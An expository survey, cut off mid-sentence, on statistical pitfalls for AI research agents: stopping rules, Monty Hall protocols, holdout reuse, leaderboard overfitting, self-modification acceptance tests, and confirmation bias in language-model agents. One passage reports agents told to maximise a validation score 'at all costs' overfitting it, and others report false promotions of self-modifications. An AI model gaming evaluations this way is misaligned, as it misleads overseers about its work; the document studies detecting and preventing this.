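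Fletcher restates the objection without presupposing p-values. He defines an experiment's confirmational unreliability as the probability that it will support a hypothesis beyond a given degree when a rival hypothesis is true. This definition works for any measure of support, including Bayesian ones. Two experiments can produce the same data and still differ greatly in this probability because of their stopping rules. Anyone who accepts the stopping rule principle must therefore say that this difference doesn't affect how strongly the data support the hypothesis. Fletcher doesn't expect committed defenders to change their minds, but he thinks they should acknowledge this consequence.

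Much of the dispute is about which of Senn's two kinds of unbiasedness to require. Error statisticians want direct unbiasedness, a guarantee that holds for every possible truth, while Bayesians accept inverse unbiasedness, which holds on average over the truths they consider possible. If nobody knows the agent's prior, the error statisticians' guarantee is safer.

Gelman takes an intermediate position in a comment on Mayo's post. He says a Bayesian can ignore a stopping rule that depends only on observed data when drawing conclusions within a model, but must account for it when checking whether the model fits. The stopping rule also affects how much the conclusions depend on the model's assumptions.

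### When selection can be ignored

Donald Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) gives conditions under which an analyst can ignore how some data came to be missing. Applied to an agent's choices, the main condition is that they depended only on data that the analyst also conditions on. The probability then splits into two parts:

$$P(\text{observations, choices} \mid \theta) = P(\text{observations} \mid \theta) \times P(\text{choices} \mid \text{observations}).$$

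The second part does not contain $\theta$, so it cancels when the analyst calculates the posterior. Rubin also requires that the analyst could learn nothing more about $\theta$ from whatever governs the choices. Fletcher's definition of a noninformative stopping rule has similar requirements. Statisticians call selection that meets both conditions ignorable.

Suppose an agent requests more records from a clinic because the earlier records looked good. An analyst who uses all the records can ignore how they were selected. But suppose the agent chose the clinic because it is in a wealthy town, and wealthy patients recover more often. The analyst must then include wealth in the model, or the clinic's results will look like stronger evidence about the treatment than they are.

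Forgetting can also make selection non-ignorable. Suppose an agent wants to know whether a coin is fair or lands heads 70% of the time. It tosses the coin until three heads appear in a row, then remembers only those three tosses. Both coins are certain to produce three heads in a row eventually, so these tosses are no evidence either way. An analyst who treated them as three ordinary tosses would wrongly favour the biased coin by $(0.7/0.5)^3 \approx 2.7$ to 1. If the agent had kept the full sequence, the analyst could ignore the stopping rule.

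### Monty Hall and protocols

The Monty Hall problem shows what can happen when someone else's selection depends on facts the reasoner can't see. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. A contestant chooses door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers to let the contestant switch to door 2.

The contestant learns that the car is behind door 1 or door 2, and also that the host chose to open door 3, so the two remaining doors don't necessarily have a probability of 1/2 each. *Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited* points out that the usual statement of the problem describes one action by the host, which is compatible with many rules for choosing a door. The table shows how the answer depends on that rule.

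| Host's rule | Chance of opening door 3 if the car is behind door 1 | Chance of opening door 3 if the car is behind door 2 | Probability of door 1 after seeing the goat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reveals a goat, choosing at random if there are two | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Always reveals a goat, and prefers door 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Always reveals a goat, and avoids door 3 if possible | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Opens door 2 or 3 at random, and may reveal the car | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

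The first rule gives the standard answer that switching wins with probability 2/3. Under the last rule, the host's choice doesn't depend on where the car is, so the contestant can ignore how the host chose, and the simple answer of 1/2 is correct.

*Monty Hall Problem Revisited Once More* (2019) considers a version in which the contestant must decide whether to switch before the host opens a door. If the host always reveals a goat, switching wins with probability 2/3, whatever his preference between doors. His preference affects the probability that the car is behind door 1, the contestant's pick, once he has opened a particular door, but the average of these probabilities is always 1/3, by the expected-posterior identity.

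A contestant who always answers 1/2 violates that identity and reasons to a foregone conclusion. She knows in advance that the host will reveal a goat and that her probability for door 1 will rise from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever door he opens.

Grunwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, study when this kind of simple updating works. The condition, known as coarsening at random, is that each message is equally likely in every situation it leaves possible. The condition fails under the standard rule because the host is twice as likely to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2 as if it is behind door 1. Grunwald and Halpern show that the condition holds rather infrequently.

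Glenn Shafer made a related point in 1985 and proposed including a protocol in the model. The protocol specifies what someone might learn at each stage and how likely each message is. As *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty* describes it, a person who receives a message learns both what it says and that they received it rather than another possible message. Shafer returned to the history and limits of updating in *Comment* (2021).

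A search tool can act like the host. Suppose there are two trials of a treatment, each equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the other. If the tool returns one at random and it is positive, the probability that both are positive is 1/2. If the tool returns a positive trial whenever there is one, that probability is 1/3. The agent sees the same document in both cases, but the correct conclusion depends on how the tool picked it.

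When the protocol is unknown, the reasoner may only be able to give a range of probabilities. If the contestant knows only that the host always reveals a goat, the probability of door 1 could be anything from 0 to 1/2. That range is still enough for her to decide, because switching can't lower her chance of winning. *Robust probability updating* (2016) extends this kind of problem to other sets of outcomes and messages, using an alternative to ordinary conditioning that makes no assumption about the unknown probabilities.

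### Good's theorem on free evidence

Whether an agent should look for more evidence is a separate question. In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), Good proved that free evidence never lowers a Bayesian's expected utility, which is the average value of the outcome according to the agent's own probabilities. If $U(a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and $X$ is the evidence, then

$$\max_a E[U(a)] \;\le\; E\Big[\max_a E[U(a) \mid X]\Big].$$

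The left side is the best the agent can expect if it acts now, and the right side is what it can expect if it looks first. Looking can't be worse, because the agent could ignore the evidence and act as it would have anyway. Looking is strictly better if some possible result would make another option better than the agent's original choice.

Suppose a doctor thinks a treatment has a 60% chance of helping a patient, worth +1, and a 40% chance of harming them, worth −1. Treating now has an expected value of +0.2, and not treating has a value of 0. A free test gives the right answer 80% of the time. If the doctor treats only after a positive result, the treatment helps with probability $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$ and harms with probability $0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.08$, so the expected value doubles to +0.4.

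The theorem assumes that looking costs nothing and doesn't change the available actions or their consequences, and that the agent expects to update correctly. The contestant who always answers 1/2 violates the last assumption. Before the host opens a door, she would accept 1/3, the fair price, for a ticket that pays 1 if the car is behind door 1. Afterwards, she would buy it back for 1/2, losing 1/6 every time, so she would be better off not watching.

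Good's theorem also concerns the agent's own decision, judged by the agent's own probabilities. It doesn't imply that more searching will help a person who sees only the agent's final report.

### Whether language models update as the identity requires

Researchers have used the expected-posterior identity to test language models. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, compared the beliefs that models expressed at the start and end of their reasoning. A second model read the text and assigned each belief a number from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted the line

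$$\text{change in belief} = \beta_0 + M \times \text{starting belief}.$$

If the models' probabilities satisfied the identity across the questions, the slope $M$ would be zero. It was positive in 51 of 54 setups that used step-by-step reasoning, so the models tended to move towards the side they already favoured. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment. The average slope per reasoning step was 0.037 for forecasting questions and 0.103 for debates about values. With a slope of 0.1, the change in a belief would be 5 percentage points higher if it started at 80% than if it started at 30%.

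The result has the opposite sign when models choose experiments. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on seven datasets from biochemistry and materials science. Each model repeatedly chose a batch of experiments and saw the results. The slope was negative, meaning the models overreacted to new data. Their beliefs changed most after the first batch.

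Akke and colleagues also found a flaw in the earlier score. If a measurement overstates the starting belief by chance, it also understates the change from that belief. Measurement noise can therefore produce a negative slope even for a perfect Bayesian. They corrected for this and still found overreaction. Such noise couldn't explain He and colleagues' positive slopes, because it lowers the slope.

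He and colleagues mostly measured how beliefs changed during reasoning, whereas Akke and colleagues gave the models new experimental results. A nonzero slope doesn't show which step went wrong. A model that updates correctly from an overconfident prior would also produce a negative slope, because its extreme beliefs would, on average, become more moderate as data arrive. Either way, a user can't assume that an agent's stated probabilities have the properties that let a Bayesian ignore the stopping rule.

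### Fishing for welcome evidence

Bernhard Salow asks in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* (2018) whether someone can deliberately set up an inquiry that they expect to support what they want to believe. Suppose a speaker hopes her talk went well and thinks there is a 50% chance that it did. She asks a friend to collect her colleagues' opinions and pass on only praise. The friend has an 80% chance of having praise to pass on if the talk went well, and a 20% chance if it didn't.

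This plan doesn't work if the speaker remembers that her friend reports only praise, because she can then treat silence as bad news. Praise raises her confidence to 80%, and silence lowers it to 20%. Each is equally likely, so her average confidence stays at 50%.

The plan would work if she failed to notice the silence. Praise would still raise her confidence to 80%, but silence would leave it at 50%, for an average of 65%. Salow argues that rational people can't intentionally bias an inquiry like this, and that their inability to do so supports the principle that a person's evidence must always show what is and isn't part of it. Philosophers known as externalists reject this principle because they think people can be mistaken about what their evidence is. If Salow is right, externalists must accept that rational people could sometimes intentionally bias an inquiry toward a conclusion they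 welcome.

An AI agent could do this by accident if it kept notes on every supporting paper but not on searches that found nothing. Each supporting paper would raise its confidence, while the failed searches would not affect its later reasoning. To avoid this, the agent would need to record the failed searches and count them as evidence.

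## Asking the same data many questions

An agent can also mislead itself with a dataset that nobody selected. For example, it might test one idea on a fixed set of patient records, then use the result to choose the next idea to test on the same records. Computer scientists call this adaptive data analysis. Confidence sequences don't solve the problem, because they let an agent keep checking a question chosen in advance as new data arrive, whereas here the agent keeps choosing new questions based on the same data.

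The usual protection is to split the data. The analyst explores one part, the training set, and checks the results on the other part, the holdout. This works very well if the analyst chooses all the questions before seeing any holdout results. Suppose there are $k$ questions, each about a share between 0 and 1, such as the share of patients that a rule classifies correctly. With $n$ records in the holdout, the chance that any answer is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

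$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

With 1,000 records, there is a 95% chance that the answers to 1,000 such questions are all within 7.3 percentage points of the truth. For a million questions, the margin grows only to 9.4 points.

The formula assumes that the questions don't depend on the holdout. Once a holdout result influences the next question, the holdout is no longer an independent check, just as the records that suggested a benefit among older patients couldn't fairly test for that benefit.

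### A high score on pure noise

Suppose a fair coin decided the label of each of the 1,000 holdout records, so no predictor can be right more than half the time on new records. The agent creates many predictors that guess at random and scores each one on the holdout. It keeps those that score above 50% and combines them by majority vote.

The kept predictors average only about 51.3% accuracy on the holdout. But each of them was lucky on the same 1,000 labels, so their small advantages add up in the vote.

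| Random predictors tested | Predictors kept | Score of the vote on the holdout | Score on new records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 50 | 57% | 50% |
| 1,000 | about 500 | 71% | 50% |
| 10,000 | about 5,000 | 96% | 50% |

Nearly all the individual scores are close to the true 50%, because the agent created those predictors without looking at the holdout. Only the combined predictor's score is badly wrong, because the agent used the earlier scores to build it.

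More careful procedures can fail in the same way. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulated analyst with 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records. Each record had 10,000 attributes, none related to the label. The analyst kept an attribute only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. A classifier built from 500 of these attributes scored over 63% on the holdout, although its true accuracy was 50%. Cross-validation, which repeats the split in several ways, would not have helped, because the analyst would still have used the same data to choose the attributes and to test the classifier.

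### How much information a choice uses

Some kinds of exploration cause much less bias than others. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) describes an analyst who studies gene activity and weight loss. The analyst plots the average activity of all the genes to choose a time period, discards the genes with low activity, and reports the gene most strongly correlated with weight change. Reporting the most correlated gene is likely to cause far more bias than using the plot to choose a time period.

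Russo and Zou derive a limit on the bias from any such process. Let $\phi_1, \ldots, \phi_m$ be all the estimates the analyst could have reported, $\mu_1, \ldots, \mu_m$ their true values, and $T$ the number of the estimate that the analyst reports. Then

$$\left|E[\phi_T - \mu_T]\right| \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,I(T;\phi)}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the size of the chance error in a single estimate. Extreme errors must be no more common than under a bell curve. The mutual information $I(T;\phi)$ measures how much the estimates, $\phi$, reveal about the analyst's choice of which one to report, $T$. One yes-or-no answer can carry at most 0.69 nats (one bit) of information.

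If the analyst chooses the estimate in advance, $I$ and the bias are both zero. If the analyst reports the largest of $m$ independent estimates with the same true value, $I$ equals $\log m$. In the earlier example of twenty pure-noise results, the bound is 2.45 standard deviations, compared with an actual bias of about 1.87. The ratio of the two gets closer to 1 as $m$ grows.

A strong real effect reduces the bias. If one gene is far more important than the others, the analyst will choose it in almost every repetition of the study, so chance has little influence on the choice. Choosing by one statistic and reporting another can also be harmless. With normally distributed data, for example, an analyst can pick the gene with the most variable readings and report its average without bias, because the sample average and the sample variance are independent.

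The bound can also be much larger than the actual bias. Suppose all the estimates are independent, and the analyst uses the first only as a random number to choose which of the others to report. The choice then carries a lot of information about the first estimate but causes no bias. The bound limits the average error, whether positive or negative, so a single result may be wrong by more. Russo and Zou give a separate bound for the average size of the error.

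The holdout's owner can limit $I$, although nobody can calculate it exactly for a language-model agent. If the agent learns about the holdout only through ten yes-or-no answers, $I$ is at most 6.9. For a holdout of 10,000 records, the bias in the accuracy of the predictor the agent chooses is then at most 1.9 percentage points, however the agent uses the answers.

Adding noise to the answers also limits how much they reveal about the data. Each answer becomes less precise, but error grows more slowly over later questions. With exact answers, the average error after $k$ adaptive questions about $n$ data points can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$. For normally distributed estimates, Russo and Zou show that gradually increasing the noise limits the growth to $k^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$. Over 10,000 questions, the error can grow by a factor of 100 with exact answers and 10 with noise, ignoring constants.

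### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues use noise more sparingly in an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst can examine the training set freely but can reach the holdout only through the algorithm. For each question, it takes these steps:

1. It calculates the answer on the training set and on the holdout.
2. It compares the gap between them with a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, plus some random noise.
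3. If the gap is below the noisy threshold, it returns the training answer. The analyst learns only that the two answers roughly agree.
4. If the gap is above the noisy threshold, it returns the holdout answer with noise added. It also deducts one unit from a fixed budget and draws new noise for the threshold.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The proof uses differential privacy, a property computer scientists developed to protect personal data. An algorithm has this property if changing a single record barely changes the probabilities of its outputs. An analyst who sees only these outputs learns little about the chance features of individual records and so can't tailor later questions to them.

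The number of questions the algorithm can answer grows exponentially with the size $n$ of the holdout. The budget, which limits how many times the training set may give a misleading answer, can grow almost as fast as $n^2$. An agent therefore uses little of its budget if the patterns it finds are usually real, but soon needs a new holdout if it keeps finding false ones.

These statements describe growth rates, and in practice the guarantee requires a lot of data. For a 95% chance that 1,000 answers are all within 5 percentage points of the truth, with a budget of ten, the constants in the theorem would require about 69 million holdout records.

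Dwork and colleagues used much less noise in their experiments than the proof requires, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover the results. With 10,000 holdout records and a threshold of 4 points, Thresholdout still prevented the false 63% score. In a second experiment, 20 of the 10,000 attributes were weakly related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

### A limit on adaptive questions

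*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) shows that no practical algorithm can accurately answer unlimited adaptive questions if one-way functions exist. These are functions that a computer can calculate quickly but can't feasibly reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them, although nobody has proved that they exist.

Under this assumption, Hardt and Ullman prove that no computationally efficient method can use $n$ samples to accurately answer slightly more than $n^3$ adaptive questions about the whole population. The exact answer for the sample is easy to compute, but it may not hold for the population.

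Their proof describes an analyst who uses the answers to work out which records are in the sample. In each round, the analyst asks about $n^2$ questions and identifies one record. Encryption hides what the questions would mean for records outside the sample, so the answering method can't use that information to avoid the attack. After about $n$ rounds, the analyst knows nearly the whole sample and can easily find a question that the method will answer badly.

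*Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to about $n^2$ questions. Efficient methods can already answer nearly that many, so little room for improvement remains. Thresholdout is consistent with this result because it stops answering when its budget runs out.

The limit applies to data with many attributes. If only a few kinds of record are possible, a large sample represents them all well and can be used to answer any question about them. At the other extreme, if each record has about $n^2$ attributes, even unlimited computing power doesn't help. Genetic studies can have this many attributes, with data on millions of positions in the genome for only hundreds of patients.

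The analyst in Hardt and Ullman's theorem tries to make the method fail and already knows the true distribution of the data. A research agent usually has neither that aim nor that knowledge. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every possible agent, but it doesn't show that ordinary agents will overfit badly.

### Leaderboards and benchmarks

Machine-learning competitions provide a practical test, because hundreds of participants may adapt their models to scores from the same holdout. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes showing a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeating the old score. After $k$ submissions scored on a holdout of $n$ examples, the error is at most about $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$, while the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with $\sqrt{k}$. The method avoids the hardness result because it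 only has to keep the best score so far accurate.

According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), even this guarantee requires a million holdout records for an error of 0.01, although the method may do better than its proof suggests. A participant can also defeat the method by opening a new account for every submission.

Ordinary leaderboards have often overfit less than the theory suggested. Blum and Hardt tested their method on submissions from a real competition on the contest platform Kaggle and found little overfitting on the original leaderboard.

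*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) summarises two larger studies from 2019. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Models scored noticeably lower on the new images, but improvements on the old tests mostly carried over to the new ones. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in over a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

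One possible explanation is that successful models tend to make similar predictions, so testing many of them is less like testing many independent ideas. Bertran and colleagues investigated another explanation, that good strategies have short descriptions, which can't hold much information about the chance features of a holdout.

Claude-based agents developed models for eight tasks, using scores from a validation set, the holdout during development. Another agent summarised each strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third agent had to rebuild the model from that summary and the training data. The rebuilt model matched or exceeded the original's score, within a 5% margin, in 38 of 41 cases.

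In a second experiment, the agents learned only whether each new model beat the previous best. On all eight tasks, they did at least as well as agents that saw exact scores. Under this restriction, with 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, an agent can reach its seventh improvement through only about 14 million sequences of answers. A holdout of 5,000 records is large enough to guarantee a margin of 4.7 percentage points across all of them.

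The researchers could still make the agents overfit by giving them direct access to the validation records and telling them to maximise the score "at all costs". In 38 of 102 cases, the validation score was then more than 10% better than the score on separate data. Rebuilding the model from a short summary exposed all 38 and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64. This test needs a capable second agent, and it fails if that agent's language model memorised the validation data during training.

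### Agents that accept their own modifications

Some agents now use benchmarks to decide whether to change their own prompts, code or tools. They propose several modifications, score them, keep the best and use the result to plan the next round. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines a false promotion as an agent accepting a modification that doesn't improve its performance on the wider population of tasks.

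The REUSE method hides all scores from the agent and shows it only which candidate, if any, was accepted. It compares each candidate with the current system on the benchmark tasks where exactly one of them succeeds. A candidate that is no better should win at most half of these tasks on average, which gives a simple p-value.

The threshold for the p-value has to cover every sequence of decisions that could have led to the comparison. Suppose the agent is in round $t$, has accepted $p$ modifications and considers $K$ candidates per round. The earlier acceptances could have happened in $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ ways. REUSE therefore allows each comparison an error probability of

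$$\frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the error allowance for the whole run. Added up over all rounds, histories and candidates, these probabilities never exceed $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 5\%$, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted modification is a real improvement.

With eight candidates per round, the allowance shrinks from about 0.0016 in the first round to about $10^{-17}$ in round 200 after three acceptances. Half of it might go to the test and half to a lower bound on the size of the improvement. If the two systems differ on 400 of 2,000 tasks, a candidate must then win by about 66 tasks in the first round and by 170 in round 200. An agent can lower the required margin by using separate development data to choose a single candidate before each test.

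Sun and colleagues tested REUSE with a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that modified a program for classifying forest cover. Each run had 200 rounds of up to eight candidates. They measured the true improvement on 50,000 examples that none of the methods could use. The table gives results for a benchmark of 2,000 examples.

| Rule for accepting modifications | Acceptances per run | False promotions in 30 runs | True final improvement (percentage points) |
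|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the highest score | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Evolutionary search ("Elite") | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 |
| Test each candidate at the 5% level | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Divide 5% equally among all planned comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

About 21% of the changes the evolutionary search accepted were false promotions. REUSE had none and still improved the system almost as much as any other rule. With 10,000 benchmark examples, REUSE again had none, while the rule of accepting the highest score had 71.

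Accepting the highest score led to about the same final performance as REUSE, so the false promotions did little lasting harm here. They matter more if someone needs to trust each change or the reported score. The benchmark overstated the final improvement by 0.43 percentage points under the highest-score rule and by 0.05 under REUSE. Dividing the error allowance equally also prevented false promotions, so the experiment doesn't show that covering all possible histories was necessary. The experiment also used one classification task and a model from 2024, which may overfit differently from a current coding agent.

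REUSE's guarantee requires a benchmark that is independent of everything else that shaped the agent. The guarantee would not hold if the language model had seen the benchmark during training, or if error messages revealed which tasks a candidate had failed.

### Using new data for each test

The simplest alternative is to test every idea on new data. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes freezing each modification before drawing a new sample of tasks to test it. If the agent revises the modification because of the result, the revised version needs another new sample. The proposal also requires a separate sample to check whether the scoring system favours the new version. Lonkar supports the proposal with proofs and a simulation but hasn't tested it on a real agent.

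An agent studying another AI model can easily get new data by generating more outputs from that model. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that look for patterns in a model's behaviour, such as a tendency to write long summaries. The false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported patterns that aren't real, was between 40% and 95% for existing methods based on language models.

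They then had the agents use half of their queries to find possible patterns and the other half to test them on new outputs. They converted the test results into e-values and set the minimum e-value based on how many patterns the agent reported. With 20 candidate patterns and a target rate of 10%, a single reported pattern needs an e-value of at least 200, but if the agent reports five, each needs at least 40. This brought the false discovery rate close to the target but reduced true discoveries by 36% on average.

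The paper's method, DISCO, recovers some of these discoveries by letting the agent decide during the search how many patterns to test. In return, the agent sees only a broad range for each e-value when choosing what to test next, and it must stop testing a pattern once the evidence is strong enough or the pattern has reached its limit of tests.

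## How language-model agents choose queries and tests

An agent can test its ideas on new data and still reach a wrong conclusion if none of the tests could have proved them wrong. For example, an agent that thinks a treatment works only in older patients might look only at trials in older patients. If the treatment works at any age, all of these trials will support the agent's idea, so the agent will never discover its mistake. Psychologists have studied this problem in people since 1960, and researchers now run similar experiments on language models.

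### The 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. The students tried to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each set. Wason told them whether each set followed the rule, and asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The correct rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

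Many students started with a narrower idea, such as numbers that increase by two, and tried sets like 8, 10, 12. These sets also follow the correct rule, so the answer was always yes. Only six students announced the correct rule on their first try. Another 22 announced a wrong rule first, and 15 of them had not tried any set that conflicted with the reasons they gave.

For each student, Wason calculated the ratio of sets incompatible with the student's reasons to sets compatible with them. The ratio averaged 1.79 for the six successful students and 0.24 for the 22 others. The successful students also tried about twice as many sets before announcing a rule, so they may simply have been more patient.

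After students learned that a rule they had announced was wrong, the next set of numbers they tried still fitted that rule in just over half of cases. One student announced that the numbers must ascend at regular intervals, heard that this was wrong, and immediately announced the same rule in different words.

### When it makes sense to test cases that fit

Psychologists often call this behaviour confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987) argue in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that much of it is a sensible habit they call the positive test strategy. A positive test examines a case that the hypothesis predicts will have some property, and a negative test examines one that it predicts won't.

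A positive test can prove a hypothesis wrong. If the hidden rule had been "three even numbers", a student who thought it was "increasing by two" could have tried 1, 3, 5 and been told no. Positive tests fail to expose a wrong hypothesis only when every case that fits the hypothesis also fits the true rule. Wason chose a very broad rule to create this situation.

In other situations, positive tests can find errors much faster. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a doctor uses a hypothesis about its causes to pick out 100 patients, of whom 60 have it. The doctor has wrongly included 40 patients and missed 40 who have the disease. Examining one of the 100 chosen patients has a 40% chance of revealing an error, compared with about 4% (40/900) for one of the other 900.

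More generally, let $t$ be the share of all cases that have the property and $h$ the share that the hypothesis picks out. Let $z^+$ be the chance that a positive test finds an error and $z^-$ the chance that a negative test does. Then

$$z^+ = 1 - \frac{t}{h} + z^-\,\frac{1-h}{h}.$$

If the hypothesis picks out about the right number of cases, so that $h = t$, this becomes $z^+ = z^-(1-t)/t$. Positive tests are more likely than negative tests to find an error whenever fewer than half of all cases have the property. In the disease example, they are nine times as likely.

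Klayman and Ha think that most real hypotheses concern properties this rare. Even Wason's rule covers only about a sixth of all sets of three numbers. Positive tests failed in his experiment because "increasing by two" covers far fewer sets than the rule does. A student who tried random sets that did not fit this hypothesis would have found an error about one time in six.

The choice also depends on which errors matter. An employer who mainly wants to avoid hiring incompetent people should check the applicants who look competent. A doctor trying to contain a serious infectious disease should check people who seem healthy, because a missed case is worse than an unnecessary treatment.

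### Expected information gain

A more general way to judge a test is by its expected information gain, the amount by which the agent expects the result to reduce its uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If an agent gives its hypotheses the probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, its entropy in bits is $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. The expected gain is the entropy before the test minus the average entropy after it, with each possible result weighted by its probability.

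For a yes-or-no test whose answer each hypothesis predicts with certainty, the gain depends only on the probability $q$ of a yes:

$$\text{gain} = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

A student in Wason's experiment might consider four rules equally likely: even numbers increasing by two, any numbers increasing by two, any increasing even numbers, and any increasing numbers. The entropy of the student's beliefs about the rule would then be 2 bits.

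| Test | Evens, by two | Any, by two | Increasing evens | Any increasing | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 8, 10 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| 1, 3, 5 | no | yes | no | yes | 1 |
| 2, 6, 8 | no | no | yes | yes | 1 |
| 1, 2, 7 | no | no | no | yes | 0.81 |
| 6, 4, 2 | no | no | no | no | 0 |

A test's value depends on whether the hypotheses disagree about its result. The second and third tests together identify the rule, because each of the four rules gives a different pair of answers. The first and last tests are a waste of time because all four rules give the same answer, as when 6, 4, 2 conflicts with every rule. The test 1, 3, 5 is useful even for a student who favours "any numbers increasing by two", which it fits, because it conflicts with at least one other rule.

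A Bayesian with these four hypotheses would still give each a probability of 25% after a yes to 6, 8, 10. Someone who becomes more confident in one of them after that answer has probably not considered the others.

An agent that is certain of one rule will calculate an expected information gain of zero for every test. To use this measure, an agent needs a list of hypotheses that includes the right one, with reasonable probabilities. A research agent with an open-ended question rarely has such a list.

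### Language models in the 2-4-6 task

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave language models a harder version of Wason's task. Each game started with three whole numbers that fitted at least four plausible rules, including the hidden one. In each of 45 turns, the model guessed the rule, proposed three numbers and learned whether they fitted the hidden rule. A program checked whether each proposal was compatible with the model's current guess.

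The experiments covered eleven setups, counting three Qwen3 models twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without. In every setup, the model proposed more compatible than incompatible tests, with the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests ranging from 0.14 to 0.72. The smallest Qwen3 model without reasoning found the rule in 6% of games, the lowest rate, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found it in 73%, the highest.

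Two prompts borrowed from studies of people improved the results. "Think in opposites" tells the model to pick one property of its last test and reverse it. The "dual-goal" prompt asks the model to find two rules, one for numbers labelled DAX and one for all other numbers, labelled MED. Klayman and Ha describe a 1980 experiment in which people given these labels did better at Wason's task while using even fewer negative tests. They treated DAX and MED as separate hypotheses and ran positive tests of both.

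In the six setups with step-by-step reasoning, the two prompts raised the average discovery rate from 42% to 56%. In the five setups without it, the average was 19% with the ordinary prompt, 25% with "think in opposites" and 13% with the dual-goal prompt.

Setups with a higher ratio of incompatible tests also tended to find the rule more often, but the ratio does not fully explain success. With reasoning switched on, the largest Qwen3 model found the rule in 41% of games instead of 33%, even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. As the table above shows, whether a test is compatible does not determine whether it is informative. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the objection to Wason's measure but use the measure because their hidden rules are generally broad. The prompts might help less, or even do harm, where the true rule is narrow.

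Training can partly replace the prompts. The researchers fine-tuned models on the tests those models had chosen when prompted to "think in opposites". The fine-tuned models then did better without the prompt on a new task, working out which objects switch on a machine, but they still did worse than models that received the prompt for that task.

All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the discovery rates say little about the best current ones.

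### Result order in a search

Number puzzles leave out much of what a research agent does, such as writing search queries and deciding which results to open. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten newer models on these tasks. They generated 1,000 small synthetic worlds, each with a question, a known answer and 19 to 29 short documents about fictional people and events. The agents could search by keyword, which returned up to three titles with short extracts, or open one document in full.

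One question was who had directed a fictional symposium in 2003. Three documents supported the right person and two supported the wrong one. The first page of results always contained one document for each person and one irrelevant document. The researchers changed only which of the two relevant documents came first. Each agent could make three tool calls in total to search for and open documents.

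Putting the wrong person's document first raised the share of wrong answers in nine of the ten models. The increase ranged from 7.6 percentage points for GLM-5 to 66 for MiniMax M2.5, with 26 for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, returned so many empty responses that even the direction of the effect is unclear.

The researchers also gave the models all five relevant documents in full, without a search tool, and detected an order effect only in Qwen3-Next, where it was 7.5 points. This comparison changes several things at once, because the models saw more evidence and didn't have to use tool calls to get it. An agent that uses its three calls to search once and open both relevant documents has seen one for each person, which gives it little reason to prefer either, so the order may break the tie. GLM-5 declined to choose in 89% of its searches, which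 helps explain its small order effect.

Document order also misled the models in different ways. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the right person's document in 58 runs and never gave the wrong answer in those. In the other 142 runs, it gave the wrong answer 43% of the time. MiniMax usually opened the right person's document but still gave the wrong answer in 66% of the runs where it did.

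### Persisting with a dead end

An agent's earlier searches can also influence its later ones. Xiao and Yu started some agents with a record of ten fabricated searches that followed a false lead, and others with an equally long record of searches about irrelevant documents. They then measured how often each agent switched to a productive line of search within its 12 remaining calls.

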